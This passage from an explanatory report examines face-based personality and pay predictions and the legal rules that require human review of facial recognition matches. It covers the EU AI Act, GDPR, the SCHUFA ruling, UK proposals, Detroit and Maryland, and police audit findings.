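### Personality and careers

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that avoids some of these problems. It used LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people who graduated from leading American MBA programmes between 2000 and 2023. An existing algorithm estimated five personality traits from each photograph: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its developers had trained it on photographs of volunteers who filled in personality questionnaires.

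Guenzel and colleagues ranked graduates by how favourable their estimated traits were for pay. In their first job after graduating, men in the top fifth earned 8.4 per cent more than those in the bottom fifth, and women earned 11.8 per cent more. The gaps shrank to 4.3 per cent for men and 4.7 per cent for women when the researchers controlled for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph, including smiling, glasses, blur and signs of editing.

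The pay figures are estimates too. The data company Revelio Labs calculated them from details such as job title, employer, location and seniority, so the study can't show whether the traits predict differences in actual pay between people in the same job. The traits remained fairly stable between LinkedIn photographs and college directory pictures taken, on average, about eight years earlier. That makes a chance effect of lighting less likely, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is measuring personality. Employers may prefer certain faces, and software that predicts success would then be reproducing their preferences. Controlling for attractiveness only partly rules this out, because employers may also favor faces that look competent or trustworthy.

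The researchers say they are not arguing for using the method in hiring. They warn that using it would mean judging people by features they can hardly change, and that someone who worked to become more conscientious might get no credit because their face would look the same. Adjusting the software to give equal results across races would not solve this problem. In a 2026 version of the paper, Guenzel and colleagues report that people earn more when their estimated traits suit their occupation, and repeat the warning about discrimination and autonomy.

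### From a group to one person

A pattern can be real across 96,909 people and still be nearly useless for choosing between two of them. In the algorithm's original validation, the correlation between its estimates and people's own questionnaire answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.36, depending on the trait. If both measures follow a bell curve, the chance that the person with the higher photo score also has the higher questionnaire score is:

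½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The algorithm would rank two people correctly 54 per cent of the time at the weakest correlation and 62 per cent at the strongest, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin. An employer using it to pick the more conscientious of two applicants would often choose the wrong one.

The pay gap is also small compared with the differences between individuals. For men, it is about $6,700, or 4.3 per cent of average first-job pay, while the middle half of salaries ranged from about $89,000 to $179,000. An employer who hires thousands of people might still profit from a slight statistical advantage, but each mistake harms a rejected applicant who has little way to contest it. A human reviewer would do better to look at the applicant's work.

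### What the EU ban covers

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI to predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence, if the prediction is based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, and that data can include their movements. The ban can therefore apply to predictions based on tracking people or on judging their character from their faces. Police could not use software like Wu and Zhang's to rate people's risk of offending from photographs alone.

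The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a person's assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police may also use some systems that combine profiling with other evidence, though the Act classifies these as high-risk. Predictions about places generally fall outside the ban, as do predictions of purely administrative offences. Russian law classed Glukhin's protest as an administrative offence. The ban also doesn't apply to an employer estimating personality from a photograph, because the employer isn't predicting crime, although the Act treats recruitment software as high-risk.

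Some of the practices in Moscow and Xinjiang might fall outside this ban even if an EU country adopted them. If officers put known protesters on a list and cameras only recognise them, the officers have made the prediction, and the software is only identifying people, which the Act regulates separately. The Act's definition of AI also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. An instruction to investigate anyone who drives a car registered to somebody else could be such a rule.

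## Legal rules that require a human decision

Lawmakers often require a human decision without evidence that people can do what the law expects of them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials remain free to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Washington State's facial recognition law, for example, requires "meaningful human review" of decisions with legal effects, by trained people who have authority to change the decision.

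Green argues that these policies have two flaws: the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies describe, and the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can "shirk accountability for algorithmic harms" because a person was supposed to catch the errors. Rite Aid's employees, for example, nominally made every decision, but the company never tested the software.

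Experiments on faces give some support to the reply that oversight can work if an organisation tests and funds it. Untrained volunteers rejected 79 per cent of even the closest false matches in Edakoth and colleagues' study, and specialist examiners did far better than passport officers with candidate lists. It is therefore too strong to say that people can't oversee face matching. Green allows for this, since he would let an agency use an algorithm if it first justified doing so, showed evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and won public approval. His criticism still applies to any law that requires a reviewer but no such evidence, and these laws are common. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as fast becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy.

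### A second look, corroboration and the power to stop

A law that requires a human decision may be asking for any of three duties, which protect people from different mistakes.

| Duty | What it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second look at the same images | Action on a match between people who look clearly different | A close lookalike |
| Independent corroboration | The arrest of a lookalike who was somewhere else | A lookalike who lives nearby and also fits the other evidence |
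| Authority to stop the process | A stop that continues after officers doubt the match | A mistake that nobody notices |

Corroboration can also catch mistakes that have nothing to do with faces, such as the wrong video clip that led to Jason Vernau's arrest.

People easily confuse a second look with corroboration because both add a step after the match. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition as an intelligence-led approach to tackling crime hotspots* describes a scheme in which staff check search results using "a range of intelligence systems and data sources". Those sources corroborate the match if they place the suspect near the crime, but if they only supply another photograph of the suspect, the check is a second look, even if staff searched several databases.

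Once someone doubts a match, their authority to act on that doubt matters. Officers already doubted the match when they questioned Shaun Thompson, but Big Brother Watch says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes, even though he showed several identity documents. A rule requiring them to let him go would have helped him more than another look at the photographs.

Organisations need this authority too. Rite Aid's staff could reject a false match but couldn't remove the picture that kept causing it.

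### The EU's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act has the most exact rule on human review. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule applies to remote biometric identification, which covers live cameras and searches of recorded footage. It doesn't apply to verification, which checks whether a person is who they claim to be, so it doesn't require anyone to review a courier's failed selfie check or a match that lets an impostor through a border gate.

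The rule that two people must confirm a match has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A country that used the exception fully could let police arrest someone after one person confirmed a match, while still requiring two people to confirm a match before a supermarket ejects a shopper.

A second reviewer probably helps less than the earlier example of two police officers suggests. In that example, only 4 per cent of false matches got past both officers, but in practice the same lookalikes tend to fool everybody. Suppose half of the false matches are easy, so that each reviewer accepts 2 per cent of them, and half are hard, so that each accepts 38 per cent. Each reviewer still accepts 20 per cent overall, but about 7 per cent now get past both, which is still a real improvement on one reviewer.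 Requiring both to approve also rejects more true matches, because two people who each recognise 90 per cent of them will both approve only about 81 per cent if they judge independently.

The word "separately" could strengthen the rule, depending on how organisations interpret it. The Act's preamble suggests that it may be enough for the system's logs to record each person's verification, and that the operator may be one of the two people. Neither the article nor the preamble explicitly bars the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer. The logs would look much the same whether the second reviewer judged the match independently or just confirmed a colleague's answer.

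A different rule bars police from making decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of remote identification. Article 26(10) applies this to searches of recorded footage, and Article 5 contains a similar sentence about live cameras. The rule may require much less than corroboration, because the Act doesn't say that the other basis for the decision must be something other than the person's face. The Kentucky detective who had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested had compared the photographs himself, and could have said that he relied on his own judgement as well as the software.

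The rule for live cameras has applied since February 2025. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14(5) and 26(10), from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, nobody in the EU has to follow the two-person rule, so there is no way to measure how well it works in practice.

### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

Older European rules also depend on the word "solely". Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises it. The exceptions for biometric data are narrower and require explicit consent or a substantial public interest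 with a basis in law.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. This is review after a complaint, the last of the five ways the human role shrinks. A courier who successfully contests a decision could still lose three weeks' pay while waiting for the review.

Police in the EU come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A national law can authorise exceptions but must provide safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

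An organisation can avoid the rules in both laws by having a person approve the software's result and then saying that the decision wasn't solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring company. A lender had refused somebody a loan after getting a score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only calculated the score and the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

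The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because SCHUFA would say it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The same reasoning could apply when a company supplies facial recognition alerts and a shop's guards follow nearly all of them. A court could look at what the guards usually did, even if they had the formal power to reject an alert. That would be a much better test than whether a human was present. But the judgment concerned credit scores under the GDPR, and another court would have to extend it to face matches or to Article 11.

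It would also have to decide what counts as drawing strongly on an alert. A high rate of agreement with the alerts isn't enough to show this, because even an excellent reviewer will accept nearly every alert if nearly every alert is right. To prove its reviewers were independent, an organisation would need to show how they responded to alerts it knew to be false.

### Bridges and the new British rules

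Court of Justice judgments given after 2020, including SCHUFA, don't bind British courts. Britain now has its own test in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

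The Act relaxed the limits on automated decisions in general but kept tighter ones for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify people. It doesn't specify how long a reviewer needs, how accurate they must be or what evidence they should have. A guard who approves every alert without looking presumably fails the test, but it is much less clear whether an officer passes by comparing two photographs for five seconds with the software's result on the screen.

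In *Bridges*, a 2020 case against South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal criticised officers' discretion over watchlists and locations. It also ruled that the force hadn't done enough to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex, as equality law required. The force had relied partly on an officer checking each match before anyone acted on it. The judges said this check wasn't enough to meet the duty, and pointed out that people make mistakes too, particularly in identification.

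A force can't use a human reviewer as a substitute for testing the software. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the algorithm searching Britain's Police National Database, which holds custody photographs, returned more false positives for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, raising the threshold reduced false positives but also successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, but lowered the threshold later that month after police complained about the effect on their work. An officer reviewing a candidate list has no say in the threshold, though it affects how many innocent people are on the list.

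The High Court's rejection of Thompson's challenge left London's current policy in place, but the government wants new legislation. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a planned law that would require police use to be "intelligence-led and proportionate", with independent testing for bias and a legal code of practice. A new watchdog could ask a court for an injunction barring a force that broke the rules from using the technology. This would be the strongest form of authority to stop, but the Home Office reserves it for extreme cases.

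As of December 2026, all of this is still a proposal, which the government intends to put in a Police Reform Bill. Many details that matter for human review will depend on the code. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked what the law itself would include, what would be left to the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. A parliamentary committee is taking evidence on police technology until February 2027.

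The Home Office's announcement doesn't say what an officer must do to check a match. It quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who expects the technology to make people safer "with a real police officer making the final decision a human one". Green's criticism applies almost exactly to that statement. Officers also made the final decisions in the London trials of 2018 and 2019, when most of the people they checked were not the people they were looking for.

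The plans extend beyond the police. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory* reports that shops would get a separate code, which the institute, a research body, wants to be compulsory. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* reports that the government also intends to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement". Having a person check the match would be especially weak protection there, because even a correct match doesn't establish someone's current immigration status.

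### Detroit and Maryland

American rules on police searches focus more on corroboration. The strictest wording is in Detroit's June 2024 settlement of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom the city's police wrongly arrested in 2020. It bars police from arresting anyone based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They may not hold the line-up unless independent and reliable evidence already links the suspect to the crime. The department must train its officers and audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

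Maryland's statewide law, in force since October 2024, allows police to use facial recognition only when investigating certain crimes. A match can help to establish probable cause only if "additional, independently obtained evidence" supports it. A trained person must also verify the result. The law treats verification and supporting evidence as separate requirements, which many policies fail to do.

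The word "independently" is the weak point in Maryland's rule. Detectives could argue that a witness who picks the suspect from a contaminated line-up has supplied independent evidence, because she hadn't seen the software's match. A judge could accept or reject that argument under Maryland's wording, whereas Detroit's settlement already resolves the question.

Even Detroit's terms may not cover a case like Alonzo Sawyer's. The probation officer whom police pressed to identify Sawyer knew him and wasn't choosing from a line-up, so a ban on contaminated line-ups wouldn't obviously exclude the officer's identification. A better rule would take into account what led police to the witness as well as what the witness told them.

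These rules also depend on police knowing that a match came from facial recognition software. Detectives who hear only that somebody "recognized" a suspect, as some did in Kimberlee Williams's case, have no reason to apply them.

Detroit's settlement applies only to the city's police department, and Maryland's law applies only within that state. Elsewhere, defendants may have to rely on general constitutional limits, as Osorio is doing in Kentucky.

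### What the rules leave open

None of these rules deals with all five ways the human role can shrink.

| How the human role shrinks | The most relevant rule | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer results are reviewed | The EU's two-person rule covers every identification that leads to action | It excludes verification, including people a border gate wrongly accepts |
| Review is faster | None of them sets a minimum time | An officer can lawfully decide in seconds |
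| The reviewer lacks independent information | Detroit and Maryland require other evidence before an arrest | They don't stop police from questioning someone because of a match |
| The reviewer lacks authority to overrule | The EU and Washington State require reviewers to have authority | Staff may still expect trouble for using it |
| Review comes only after a complaint | Detroit, Maryland and the two-person rule act beforehand | Article 22 often allows human review to wait until someone objects |

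The most surprising omission from these rules is the time reviewers get. A law could require an organisation to show that its reviewers perform acceptably in the time they actually have. The organisation could then choose between slower reviews, a higher threshold and fewer alerts. A minimum number of seconds would be a crude rule, and on the street it would sometimes mean losing a wanted person.

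Corroboration rules apply most clearly to arrests, because an arrest needs legal grounds that a court can examine later. Courts don't usually review a five-minute stop or an escort out of a supermarket, so people subjected to these smaller intrusions may get only a second look at the match rather than a check for other evidence.

### Whether anyone measures compliance

Under their own rules for database searches, police in Britain are supposed to treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and make further enquiries before acting on it. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before taking action. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says some less experienced investigators didn't always understand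 that they had to.

Inspectors found only a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology and took inappropriate action. This is mildly reassuring, but the inspectors visited eight organisations, and their findings don't show how often this happens across the more than 300,000 searches that British law enforcement requests each year.

The Home Office also surveyed 779 people licensed to use the Police National Database. A facial recognition match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13 per cent of eligible users took part, so the true figures could be higher or lower. The investigators who receive these users' search results may well know less.

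Forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results:

| What forces did | Number of forces |
|---|---:|
| Audited more records than required | 10 |
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Had an auditor who couldn't access the database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

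Two forces complied, and the ten that did extra audits presumably did too, which makes 12 of 43, or 28 per cent. That is a poor result for a rule under which forces only have to look at one record in a hundred. Some of the 22 may have done the audits and failed to report them properly, but those responsible for national oversight can't tell which.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reached a more favourable conclusion after auditing five police forces' use of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that compliance was stronger for live cameras than for database searches. The forces accepted 93 of the regulator's 107 recommendations in full and the other 14 in part. Greater Manchester Police had no policy for using the national database and hadn't defined who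 was responsible for what.

The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different things. The regulator's auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. A force could do well in such an audit and still have officers who accept half of the false matches they see, which a policy document would not reveal.

The Washington Post's review is the closest thing to a compliance check in the United States. It found that departments arresting people without independent evidence were mostly breaking their own policies. Many of those policies already required the corroboration that a law would require. A law adds consequences, such as a judge refusing a warrant, but only if the judge learns about the facial recognition match.

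The inspectorate wants clearer British rules on audits by June 2027, and better data on search outcomes by the end of that year. It can't yet say for certain whether the bias found in the national database's algorithm has contributed to any wrongful arrests.
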